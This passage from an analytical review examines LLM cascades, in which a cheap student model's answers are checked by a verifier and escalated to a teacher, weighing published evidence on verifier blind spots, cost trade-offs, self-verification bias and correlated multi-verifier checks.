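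An observed β near one half is compatible with quite different true values, because the 67 apparent errors could include both unrecognised right answers and cut-off solutions. In an invented example, the 67 consist of 12 real errors, 30 unrecognised right answers and 25 cut-off solutions, and the verifier accepts 4, 28 and none of them. The observed β would then be 32/67, or 48%, while the true β would be 4/12, or 33%. It's equally possible that nearly all of the 67 were real errors.

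The same uncertainty affects the dashboard experiment. A cascade can have a higher error rate than its student only if the teacher replaces right answers with wrong ones, which should be rare. Yet about 13% of the control cascade's answers were wrong, while Qwen reports a raw error rate of only 8.4% for the student. If the student's true error rate had been 8.4% and the verifier had accepted half of those errors, the blind-spot mass would have been 4.2%, not far above the dashboard's 3%, although the dashboard would still have missed every accepted error. So the experiment is good evidence that a dashboard can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence that an ordinary cascade of these models has a 10-point gap.

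The way answers were scored could also have contributed to the rise with retraining. Rajput and colleagues report that continued training eventually broke the student's output format, and that its measured error rate rose to 100%. An answer in a broken format may still contain the right number, and they don't state how many of the errors behind the 32% had a broken format.

Someone could settle much of this by reading the answers. Rajput and colleagues have released their code and data, and say that anyone can regenerate their figures from the stored measurements without a GPU or a paid account. If the files include the students' full solutions, a person could sort the 32B student's 67 wrong answers in an afternoon.

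### Other limits of the study

The preprint comes from a company, AltSlate Labs, and no independent replication or published critique seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Each retraining setup was run only once, so another random seed could have given a different path from 14% to 32%. Rajput and colleagues argue that the gap between the dashboard's figure and the true one is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed. That seems reasonable as evidence that the gap exists, but the 32% is still the worst point of one run. The comparisons between students of different sizes, and between verifiers, involved no training, so they don't have this weakness.

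All the tests with language models use mathematics. A verifier can rework a word problem and compare results, which it can't do in the same way for a summary or a legal argument. Its blind spot on such tasks could be larger or smaller. The answer key also contains only final answers. If a student reaches the right number by bad reasoning and the verifier rejects the solution, the experiment counts a false reject, even though the rejection was reasonable.

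Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested open-ended tasks, such as checking long factual texts or reviewing code. These tasks have no simple answer key, so they suggest using a "super-verifier" instead, an expensive group of models first checked against mathematics problems with known answers. This assumes that the group would be as reliable on the new task as it was on mathematics, and the researchers would miss any errors it shared with the cheap verifier.

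The models date from 2024 and 2025. Both students and verifiers have improved since then, and β depends on the pair, so the percentages can't serve as estimates for a cascade built today. An operator would have to measure β with its own models and its own kind of query.

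## Does a stronger student leave more errors hidden?

A stronger student makes fewer mistakes (a lower raw error rate q), but verifiers tend to accept a larger share of them (a higher blind-spot rate β), so the number of hidden errors can rise or fall.

### Six students and one verifier

Rajput and colleagues measured β for six students from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each student answered GSM8K problems without retraining, and gpt-4o-mini checked the answers. The verifier accepted 12% of the 0.5B student's wrong answers (95% interval 8–17%) and 55% of the 14B student's (44–66%), a difference far too large to be chance.

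There is no clear trend in β from 7B to 32B. The intervals for the 7B, 14B and 32B students all lie between roughly 35% and 65%, so β could rise, stay flat or fall as the student gets larger. An operator choosing between a 7B and a 32B student can't tell from these results which model's errors are easier to catch.

A capable student with a weak verifier is the combination to worry about. Rajput and colleagues conclude that the blind spot is worst when both the student and the verifier are cheap, but their results contradict the part about the student, because the smallest and cheapest student in their sweep had the lowest β.

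All six students come from one family and the verifier comes from another company, so a shared model family can't explain the rise. Faulty answer keys and scoring mistakes could explain part of it, since they make up a larger share of a strong student's apparent errors. The students also got different problems wrong, which complicates the comparison.

### Comparing students on the same problems

Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard problems. The verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers to easy problems and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, regardless of which student wrote them. A weak student gets 80 of each kind wrong, so its β is 40%. A strong student gets 10 easy and 40 hard problems wrong, so its β is 52%. The strong student has a higher β even though its errors are no more convincing than the weak student's on the same problem.

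Zhou and colleagues designed their comparison to remove this effect. They used 15 models, each as both a student and a verifier, on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language. Each model answered every problem 64 times. To compare how often verifiers caught errors, they kept only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly picked one wrong answer per model, and they averaged the results over eight such picks.

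The differences remained large. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the results for mathematics were:

| Student | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 83% |

Nearly all the verifiers showed the same general pattern in all three subject areas. The pattern also held when Zhou and colleagues changed the verifier's instructions or used verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict.

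The verifier in the table is from the same broad family as the stronger student, which could explain some of the difference. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that verification helps less when the verifier is similar to the model it checks. But the rise also appeared with verifiers from other families and in the sweep by Rajput and colleagues.

For ordinary verifiers, the filter may matter less than the invented example suggests. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the share of errors these verifiers caught. The cascade study's results fit this finding. On hard MATH problems, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the 7B student's errors, which is within the range for the larger students on the much easier GSM8K. The filter matters more for verifiers that reason at length, because they caught more errors on easier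 problems.

The filter also changes what β means. If Qwen3-32B solves a problem 63 times out of 64, its single failure counts as much as a mistake that Llama-3.1-8B makes almost every time. In live traffic, most of a student's errors come from problems it often gets wrong. The 83% is therefore good evidence that strong models' errors are harder to catch, but it isn't an estimate of β for a cascade with Qwen3-32B as the student.

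### Evidence from newer models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find mistakes in proofs written by leading models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for recent competition problems, and human experts graded each step of 200 of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three; only 4 of its 72 proofs were entirely correct. When the same three models acted as verifiers, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than the other two models' errors.

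This result avoids some of the problems with the earlier ones. Experts judged the proofs directly, so a mistake in an answer key couldn't make a correct proof look wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 also found its own errors easier to catch than the stronger models' errors, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if it favoured its own work. However, the comparison covers only three students and isn't restricted to problems that all of them got wrong. The result also isn't fully independent of the study by Zhou and colleagues, because Austin Xu and Shafiq Joty worked on both. Han repeats the claim that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, but cites Zhou and colleagues as the evidence.

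No study published by early October 2026 seems to have compared weaker and stronger students using that year's models. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests current models, including GPT-6 Astra, but on a different task. Its 19 models write programs that check solutions to agent tasks. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones, so their main fault was rejecting valid work. The benchmark doesn't compare weak students with strong ones, so it neither supports nor contradicts the trend.

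### Why strong models' errors may be harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models often make errors that are easy to see, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In one of their examples, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this answer.

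A stronger student might make a different mistake, such as assuming that the two people can't pick the same prime. That would leave 30 possible ordered pairs, of which 10 include the number 2, so the probability of an even sum would be 20/30, or 2/3. This solution is internally consistent and its arithmetic is correct. A verifier has to check the assumption against the question, which doesn't rule out picking the same number, to catch the error.

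To test the explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors were less common in wrong answers from more capable models. Rajput and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results, but didn't classify the students' errors to test it.

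The analysis shows that stronger models make fewer surface errors and that verifiers catch fewer of their mistakes. It doesn't show that having fewer surface errors makes the mistakes harder to catch, because stronger models differ in many other ways. A more direct test would take the wrong answers from a single model and check whether verifiers reject the ones with surface errors more often. The researchers measured surface errors and verifier catch rates on the same set of wrong answers, so they probably already have the data for this.

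GPT-4.1-mini could also have a blind spot. If it misses contradictions more often when a strong model wrote the answer, surface errors would appear to decline faster than they do. Human readers could check this on a sample. For now, the explanation for the rise in β is plausible and fits the data, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself.

### How far must the error rate fall?

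Replacing a student reduces the blind-spot mass, qβ, only if q falls by a larger factor than β rises:

old q / new q > new β / old β

In the sweep by Rajput and colleagues, β rose from 12% for the 0.5B student to 55% for the 14B student, a factor of 4.6. The 14B student would leave fewer hidden errors only if its raw error rate were more than 4.6 times lower than the 0.5B student's.

The table below uses these values of β with invented raw error rates of 40% and 10%. It also assumes that the verifier rejects 5% of right answers and that the teacher gets 10% of escalated queries wrong.

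| | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate (q) | 40% | 10% |
| Blind-spot rate (β) | 12% | 55% |
| Student errors caught, share of all queries | 35.2% | 4.5% |
| Blind-spot mass (qβ) | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Escalation rate (e) | 38.2% | 9.0% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Teacher's errors, share of all queries | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Delivered error (ε) | 8.6% | 6.4% |

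The strong student makes a quarter as many mistakes as the weaker one, but the reduction is entirely in errors that the verifier would have caught. Hidden errors rise slightly. An accepted answer is still a little more likely to be correct, because the cascade accepts far more correct answers.

The user also gets fewer wrong answers overall with the strong student, because the teacher makes mistakes too and has far fewer queries to answer. But if the teacher got less than about 2.4% of escalated queries wrong with either student, the user would get more wrong answers with the strong student. The calculation may overstate the strong student's advantage, because the queries it fails on are likely to be harder for the teacher as well.

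Hidden errors can't keep rising as students improve, because β can't exceed 100%. In this example, any student with a raw error rate below 4.8% would leave fewer hidden errors than the weak student, even if the verifier accepted all the student's mistakes. Rajput and colleagues' warning that "the problem grows rather than shrinks with progress on the cheap model" may be true of β, but it must eventually become false for the number of hidden errors.

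### What the measured error rates imply

Rajput and colleagues don't list the raw error rate for each student in the sweep, but the wrong-answer counts inferred in the previous section give a rough idea. For the 14B student, they imply a far higher rate than Qwen's own report does, and the choice between the two sources reverses the answer:

| Source of the raw error rates | | 0.5B student | 14B student |
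|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade study (inferred) | Raw error rate (q) | about 57% | about 25% |
| | Hidden errors (qβ) | about 7% | about 14% |
| *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | Raw error rate (q) | 50.4% | 5.2% |
| | Hidden errors (qβ) | 6.0% | 2.9% |

Hidden errors doubled in the cascade study's counts, where the raw error rate fell only 2.3-fold, but halved in Qwen's figures, where that rate fell almost tenfold.

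The lower rows combine one team's error rates with another team's β. This is risky because β might differ between the two sets of errors, but it hardly affects the comparison. Even if the verifier had accepted every mistake by the 14B student, hidden errors would have been 5.2% of queries, still a little below the 6.0% estimated for the 0.5B student.

The better student in the cascade study delivered more hidden errors if the extra errors were real, but probably fewer if many of them were scoring mistakes. The sweep is therefore much better evidence that β can rise than that a better student leaves a cascade's users with more hidden errors.

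It is even less clear whether larger students leave more errors hidden. The cascade study's count of wrong answers and the wide interval for β put the 32B student's hidden errors at roughly 8–15% of queries, which could be more or fewer than the 14B student's.

Zhou and colleagues measured something different, the share of answers accepted by a verifier that were correct. On 181 mathematics problems of similar difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering. Filtering by GPT-4o helped the weaker model more, reducing the gap to 2.5 points, but the stronger model's accepted answers were still more often correct.

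We can't tell from this which Gemma model would leave more hidden errors across all queries. In the invented example above, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, while hidden errors rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of queries. To compare the models by blind-spot mass, we would also need to know how many of each model's answers GPT-4o accepted.

The verifier may add little when the student is already good. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o checked every answer from Qwen3-4B, but filtering reduced the error rate only from 6.2% to 4.6%.

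## What does a stronger or less closely related verifier buy, and what does it cost?

A stronger verifier can catch most of the errors that a weak one misses, but the operator pays to run it on every query and pays for more calls to the teacher. A verifier from a different model family than the student may also catch more errors, and it needn't cost more.

### Three verifiers for one student

Rajput and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-7B student hard problems from MATH and had three OpenAI models check its answers. The student got 39% of the problems wrong.

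| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted (β) | 95% interval | Hidden errors, share of all queries (qβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 42% | 32–53% | about 16% |
| gpt-5-mini | 9% | 4–17% | about 3.5% |
| gpt-4.1 | 5% | 2–12% | about 2% |

The two stronger verifiers are too close to rank, but the gap between them and gpt-4o-mini is far too large to be due to chance. The test seems to have used 200 problems. The paper's appendix says 300, but the widths of the published intervals fit 200.

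The stronger verifier, gpt-4.1, also rejects some right answers. It rejected 46% of the student's answers. It caught about 95% of the errors, which account for 37 of those 46 percentage points. The other 9 points must be right answers. The student was right on 61% of the problems, so the false-reject rate f is about 9/61, or 15%.

Scoring mistakes also seem to matter less here than in the GSM8K tests, because gpt-4.1 accepted only about 4 of the 78 answers marked wrong. If it accepts 85% of right answers, probably at most about 5 of those 78 were actually right.

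### Does the saving disappear?

Rajput and colleagues argue that removing the blind spot by using gpt-4.1 as the verifier "gives the cost back", because gpt-4.1 escalates more queries than the student gets wrong. But most of the escalation cost comes from the student, which gets 39% of these queries wrong. A verifier that made no mistakes would still have escalated all of those, only 7 points fewer than the 46% that gpt-4.1 escalated. gpt-4.1 also caught more errors than the 46% it would have caught by rejecting the same number of answers at random.

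Whether a saving remains depends on prices. Suppose a call to the student costs 1 unit, a call to the verifier 2 and a call to the teacher 10. The cost formula gives

C = 1 + 2 + 0.46 × 10 = 7.6

which is 24% less than sending every query to the teacher. Justified escalations account for 3.7 units and false rejects for 0.9. The table shows how the result changes with other prices.

| Price of student, verifier, teacher | Cost with gpt-4.1's error rates | Saving | Saving with a perfect verifier at the same price |
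|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | 7.6 | 24% | 31% |
| 1, 5, 10 | 10.6 | −6% | 1% |
| 1, 10, 10 | 15.6 | −56% | −49% |
| 1, 2, 50 | 26.0 | 48% | 55% |

The verifier's price affects savings much more than its false rejects do. If the teacher costs 10 units, the cascade saves money only when the verifier costs less than 4.4. So the claim is right for an operator whose verifier costs half as much as the teacher, but mainly because checking every query is so expensive. Even a perfect verifier would save almost nothing at that price.

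A verifier can easily become that expensive. In examples Zhou and colleagues examined, verifiers worked out their own solutions and compared them with the student's. If the same model is both verifier and teacher, the operator may pay for its solution twice, once during the check and again after a rejection.

A better student also increases the saving. If the student got only 10% of queries wrong and gpt-4.1's error rates stayed the same, the escalation rate would fall to 23% and the cost to 5.3 units, a saving of 47%. More than half of the escalations would be false rejects, because the student would make few errors. In practice β would probably be higher, since stronger students' errors are harder to detect.

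An operator choosing a verifier also needs to know how much each avoided error costs. Suppose the weak verifier costs 0.5 units and rejects 5% of correct answers. Suppose also that the teacher gets 20% of escalated queries wrong, whichever verifier is used.

| | Weak verifier (β = 42%) | Strong verifier (β = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate (e) | about 26% | 46% |
| Cost per query | about 4.1 | 7.6 |
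| Delivered error (ε) | about 22% | about 11% |

The strong verifier adds about 3.5 units to the cost of each query and prevents about one wrong answer in ten queries. Each error avoided therefore costs about 34 units, as much as three to four teacher calls. That price is low for an error that would lead to a bad medical decision, but probably high for one that would put a photo in the wrong folder.

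Rajput and colleagues conclude that a fixed verifier can't have both a low blind-spot rate and a low cost. One student and three verifiers are limited evidence for such a general rule. In addition, gpt-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, had a blind-spot rate similar to gpt-4.1's, though its actual cost depends on how much it reasons before giving a verdict.

### Which problems reward a better verifier

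Zhou and colleagues tested how a verifier's own problem-solving ability affects its judgments. They scored each verifier by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often their 15 models solved it.

| Problems | How often the models solved them | What happened as verifiers became more able |
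|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | Accuracy rose steadily, then sharply among verifiers that could solve about 90% of problems themselves |
| Medium | 40–50% | Accuracy rose steadily |
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, accuracy levelled off near 0.65; in knowledge and natural-language reasoning, it stayed flat |

A balanced accuracy of 0.65 is poor. A verifier could reach it by accepting 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

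By contrast, gpt-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of about 0.90 on the hard MATH problems. Both results can be true because "hard" means different things in the two studies. The 7B student solved 61% of the problems in the cascade experiment, so many of them would probably count as medium or easy on Zhou and colleagues' scale.

They also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty with a weak or mid-strength student. When the student was the strong Qwen2.5-72B, neither verifier improved the accuracy of accepted answers by more than about 10 percentage points at any level of difficulty. On natural-language reasoning, the small verifier caught more of this student's errors than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was better at accepting correct answers. An operator who already uses a strong student may therefore gain little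 from a moderately better verifier.

Difficulty had a clearer effect on false rejects, with verifiers rejecting right answers more often on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is partly because a verifier compares the answer with its own solution, which is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. In a cascade, false rejects on hard problems are more harmful because the teacher is also more likely to replace the right answer with a wrong one.

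### Checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because a verifier can't judge them by recomputing a final number. Pandit and colleagues had verifiers mark each step of the 200 competition proofs in Hard2Verify, and a proof passed only if the verifier accepted every step. The rates below are calculated from each verifier's published summary scores, which imply that 42 of the proofs were correct and 158 faulty.

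| Verifier | Faulty proofs accepted (β) | Correct proofs rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 17% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 23% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 2% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini were statistically tied on the hard MATH problems, but here GPT-4.1 accepted four in five faulty proofs and GPT-5-Mini accepted one in six. The proofs also came from much stronger student models than the 7B model, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference. Either way, an operator can't assume that a verifier's β on short answers will hold for long arguments.

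Weak verifiers failed here by approving nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were equal in general but proved it at only one point. The open-weight verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step, but the human annotators rejected it.

Model size is a poor guide to performance on this task. gpt-oss-20B missed far fewer faulty proofs than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also reasons at length before answering, and Pandit and colleagues found that this helps. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100, while a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort verdicts barely helped. A small model can therefore be a good verifier, but if it reasons at length, its price per token understates its total cost because it writes many tokens.

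These results also suggest that the plateau near 0.65 isn't a fixed limit. Only 21% of the proofs were correct, which would put the problems in the hard group, yet GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.90. The strongest verifiers available to Zhou and colleagues were GPT-4o and open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Newer verifiers may handle harder problems, although judging proofs and judging final answers are different tasks.

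The scores for catching faulty proofs may be slightly too high, because a verifier gets credit for rejecting a faulty proof even if it objects to a correct step and misses the real mistake. A cascade would still benefit from that rejection, because the query would go to the teacher.

### Models that check themselves or their relatives

The cheapest option is to have the student check its own answers, as AutoMix does. An operator could also use a larger model from the same family to check them. Lu and colleagues compared both options with verifiers from other families, using 37 models and 9 benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the student's accuracy on all answers. In the opening example of 1,000 queries, the student answered 80% correctly and 92.7% of the accepted answers were correct, so the gain was 12.7 points.

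Verifiers from other model families generally produced the largest gains, and having a model check its own answers produced the smallest. Among the 21 models trained to follow instructions or reason, the more capable ones accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Part of this pattern may come from the students' ability rather than how closely they are related to the verifier. When a model checks itself, a more capable verifier is also a more capable student, and more capable students make errors that are harder for any verifier to catch. The same problem affects comparisons within families, since stronger families also have stronger students. The mix of students varied less between verifiers when they checked other families, so that result isolates the verifier's ability better.

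Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using numerical representations of the text. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This could again partly reflect the models' strength, because two strong models often write similar solutions. The study also counts DeepSeek models distilled onto Qwen models as a separate family from Qwen, so some "cross-family" pairs are related. That probably makes the benefit of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

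A second look by the same model may add little if the model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, because most of the remaining mistakes will be ones it can't. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking their work in 96% of their solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

#### Separating kinship from ability

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more directly addresses the difficulty of separating a verifier's strength from how closely it is related to the model it checks. The study tested six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images such as scans. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

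The researchers then had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written each answer. Their statistical model adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts half of another model's comparable errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

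One explanation is that the verifier repeats the original mistake. Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers. When the first answer was wrong, the new one was the same or compatible with it 79.0% of the time. Hiding the student's answer from the verifier therefore helps little if both roles use the same model.

They also developed a more demanding self-check, in which the model produces a rival answer, identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the two, and looks for that detail without being shown either answer. This reduced average false acceptance from about 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that the share of correct answers rejected rose from about 16% to 38%. In a cascade, the operator would have to pay for the extra checking steps and for many more unnecessary teacher calls.

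The 71.0% figure shouldn't be applied to cascades in general, because in a side comparison false acceptance was 22–34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. The evidence that models favour their own errors is more useful than the exact rate, though it comes from small models and image questions.

#### What Tsui's 64.5% measures

The 64.5% that Han cites for models checking their own work is easy to misread. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested each of the 14 models with the same error in the user's message and, separately, in the model's own unfinished reply, then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer.

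The average blind spot of 64.5% is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80, or 64.5%. The figure is not the share of a model's own mistakes that it misses. Tsui inserted the errors or took them from other models' solutions so that the message and the reply would contain the same mistake.

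A cascade's verifier reads the student's answer in a new prompt, which is closer to the version where the error comes from the user. The 64.5% drop is therefore weak evidence about β, even when a model checks itself. In a smaller but more relevant test, Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if someone else had made them, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. This fits the finding that models often repeat a mistake when they take a fresh look, although some of those errors may have been too hard for the model to correct.

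#### Leading models on their own proofs

The own-error effect doesn't appear in every test. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check their own proofs and each other's.

| Verifier | GPT-5's faulty steps accepted | Gemini 2.5 Pro's faulty steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 25% |

Both verifiers caught a slightly smaller share of Gemini's errors, and neither was clearly more lenient towards its own errors. With Gemini as the only verifier, this difference would have looked like self-preference. Two models on one benchmark can't rule out self-preference in other strong models, but an operator should measure it rather than assume it is as large as in the medical study.

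An unrelated verifier is still a sensible default. It may cost no more per call than a related one of similar ability, and none of these studies found that choosing one made verification worse overall. But being unrelated doesn't necessarily make up for weak ability, as GPT-4.1's results on proofs written by other companies' models suggest. Several verifiers used together may also all miss the same errors.

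### Tasks where checking is no easier than answering

Most of the cascade evidence comes from mathematics, which may favour verifiers. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions about facts or specialised knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in. But if a student names the wrong author of a novel, a verifier without outside sources needs the correct name to catch the error, and with that name it could have answered the question itself.

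For factual queries, a larger verifier's advantage may therefore come mostly from its broader knowledge. Giving a cheap verifier a source document, as AutoMix does, could be a better use of money than running a larger one.

### When verifiers reject too much

*VerifierBench* reports the opposite problem in model-written programs that check solutions. These programs mostly err by rejecting valid solutions. Those written by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score in the main comparison, accepted 5.4% of invalid solutions and rejected 32.6% of valid ones.

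GPT-6 Astra wrote one program to check whether an agent had handled a credit-card request correctly, but left a harmless lookup of the customer's dispute history off the program's list of permitted operations. All nine valid solutions in the test used that lookup, so the program rejected them all. A person or model reading the solutions might have noticed that the lookup was allowed, but a program applies only the rules its author wrote.

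On average, the programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they checked calls to software tools, 40.2% when they checked code changes, and 27.7% when they checked an agent's actions or their effects. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With GPT-6 Astra, raising the reasoning effort changed the overall score by about one point or less, and on one group of tasks it led to 128 new false acceptances while correcting only three.

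In records covering nine models, 87.9–96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they saw. The low false-acceptance rate is therefore less impressive, because these programs can't accept an invalid solution. If 30% of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected everything, its false-acceptance rate would be 7.7% on the remaining tasks, compared with 5.4% overall.

In a cascade, such a checker would be expensive but easy to notice. At GPT-6 Astra's average rates, a cascade whose student is wrong on 20% of queries would escalate 45% of all queries, and more than half of those escalations would be unnecessary. On tasks where the checker rejected everything, every query would go to the teacher. The operator could find these faults before deployment by running each checker on a few known-correct solutions, including some that solve the task in different ways.

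## Do several verifiers catch what one misses?

An operator can have several verifiers check each answer, deliver it if all of them accept it, and otherwise send the query to the teacher. How many more errors this catches depends on how often the verifiers miss the same ones.

### If every check fails independently

If each verifier accepts 30% of the student's wrong answers, independently of the others, then two verifiers both accept 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the errors, all three of three verifiers accept 2.7%, and all five of five accept 0.24%. In the opening example, where the student makes 200 errors on 1,000 queries, hidden errors would fall from 60 with one verifier to 18 with two, and to fewer than one with five.

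Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, puts this in terms of odds. Before any check, the odds that an answer is right are (1 − q)/q. Each verifier that accepts the answer multiplies those odds by

(1 − f)/β

because verifiers accept right answers at the rate 1 − f and wrong ones at the rate β. In Aksu's example, the student is right 55% of the time, and each verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so every acceptance multiplies the odds by four. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 83% after one check, 95.1% after two and 99.92% after five.

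Aksu warns that using several verifiers works only if each check brings new evidence. Verifiers that recheck the same evidence with the same weaknesses soon add almost nothing.

### Why later checks catch fewer errors

Han gives each wrong answer its own chance of passing a check, here called α, so β is the average of α. A wrong answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of wrong answers that pass all k, written β_k, is the average of αᵏ. The model assumes that α stays the same from one check to the next, which suits repeated runs of one verifier with some randomness, or several closely related verifiers.

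Han's paper uses β for something else, so its formulas need translating:

| Quantity | Symbol here | Han's symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the student's answers that are right | 1 − q | p₀ |
| Share of wrong answers that one check accepts | β | ᾱ |
| Share of wrong answers that all k checks accept | β_k | m_k |
| Share of right answers that one check accepts | 1 − f | β |

Suppose 150 of the student's 200 errors are obvious, with an α of 0.1, and the other 50 are convincing, with an α of 0.9. The average α is still 0.30.

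| Checks passed | Obvious errors left | Convincing errors left | Total | Total if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 15 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 42 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

The first check removes 135 obvious errors but only 5 convincing ones. Three-quarters of the errors that reach the second check are therefore convincing, so it accepts 70% of the errors it receives instead of 30%. The third check accepts 87%. The later verifiers are no worse at catching either kind of error, but they receive only errors that an earlier one missed.

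In Han's main example, α varies smoothly from error to error. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how much it varies. At 0 the checks are independent, and at 1 every later check repeats the first verdict. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are right, assuming that the student is right half the time, β and the correlation are both 0.3, and the verifiers never reject a right answer.

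| Checks | If independent | Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as if the checks were independent. Later checks also remove a smaller share of the remaining errors. Independent checks would each remove 70%, but in Han's model an operator must eventually double the number of checks to cut the remaining errors to about a third.

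### Errors that no check catches

In that example the share of right answers still approaches 100%, because every error has some chance of being caught. Now suppose the student is right on 80% of queries and the verifiers always accept 10% of its errors. Those errors make up 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of all queries. Even if the checks catch every other error and never reject a right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is at most

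0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02) = 97.6%

A different kind of check can raise this ceiling if it catches some of the remaining 2%, but more checks of the same kind can't. Han therefore recommends paying for a verifier from another model family, a software tool or an outside source of evidence before paying for more runs of the same verifier.

### Estimating the overlap

Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation. The operator collects the student's own errors on questions with known answers, runs the verifier twice on each, and calculates

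correlation = (β_2 − β²) / (β(1 − β))

In the example with obvious and convincing errors, the verifier accepts 60 of the 200 errors on one run and 42 on both runs, so β is 0.30 and β_2 is 0.21. The correlation is (0.21 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.57. Han tested the method on 4,000 simulated errors with a true correlation of 0.30, and two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274. The method requires a verifier with some randomness, since one that returns stored verdicts would always agree with itself.

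With two different verifiers, the operator can simply count the wrong answers that both accept. This gives the pair's β without any model.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate because it depends on errors with an α of exactly 1, which a few verdicts can't distinguish from errors that nearly always pass. Han simulated two cases that differ only in the hardest 10% of errors, which always pass in the first case and pass 97% of the time in the second. With a student that is right half the time, the ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. With five verdicts per error, the results looked almost the same, because an error with an α of 0.97 passes all five checks 86% of the time. With 50 verdicts, it passes them all only 22% of the time, and the difference became clear. An operator with a few verdicts per error can therefore predict what a second or third check would add, but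 can't predict the ceiling.

### What extra checks cost

Each verifier also rejects some right answers. If four verifiers each reject 5% of them independently, the share of right answers that at least one rejects is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

In Aksu's example, each verifier rejects 20% of right answers, so only a third would pass all five checks. Overlap helps because if all four verifiers rejected the same right answers, the total rejected would stay at 5%.

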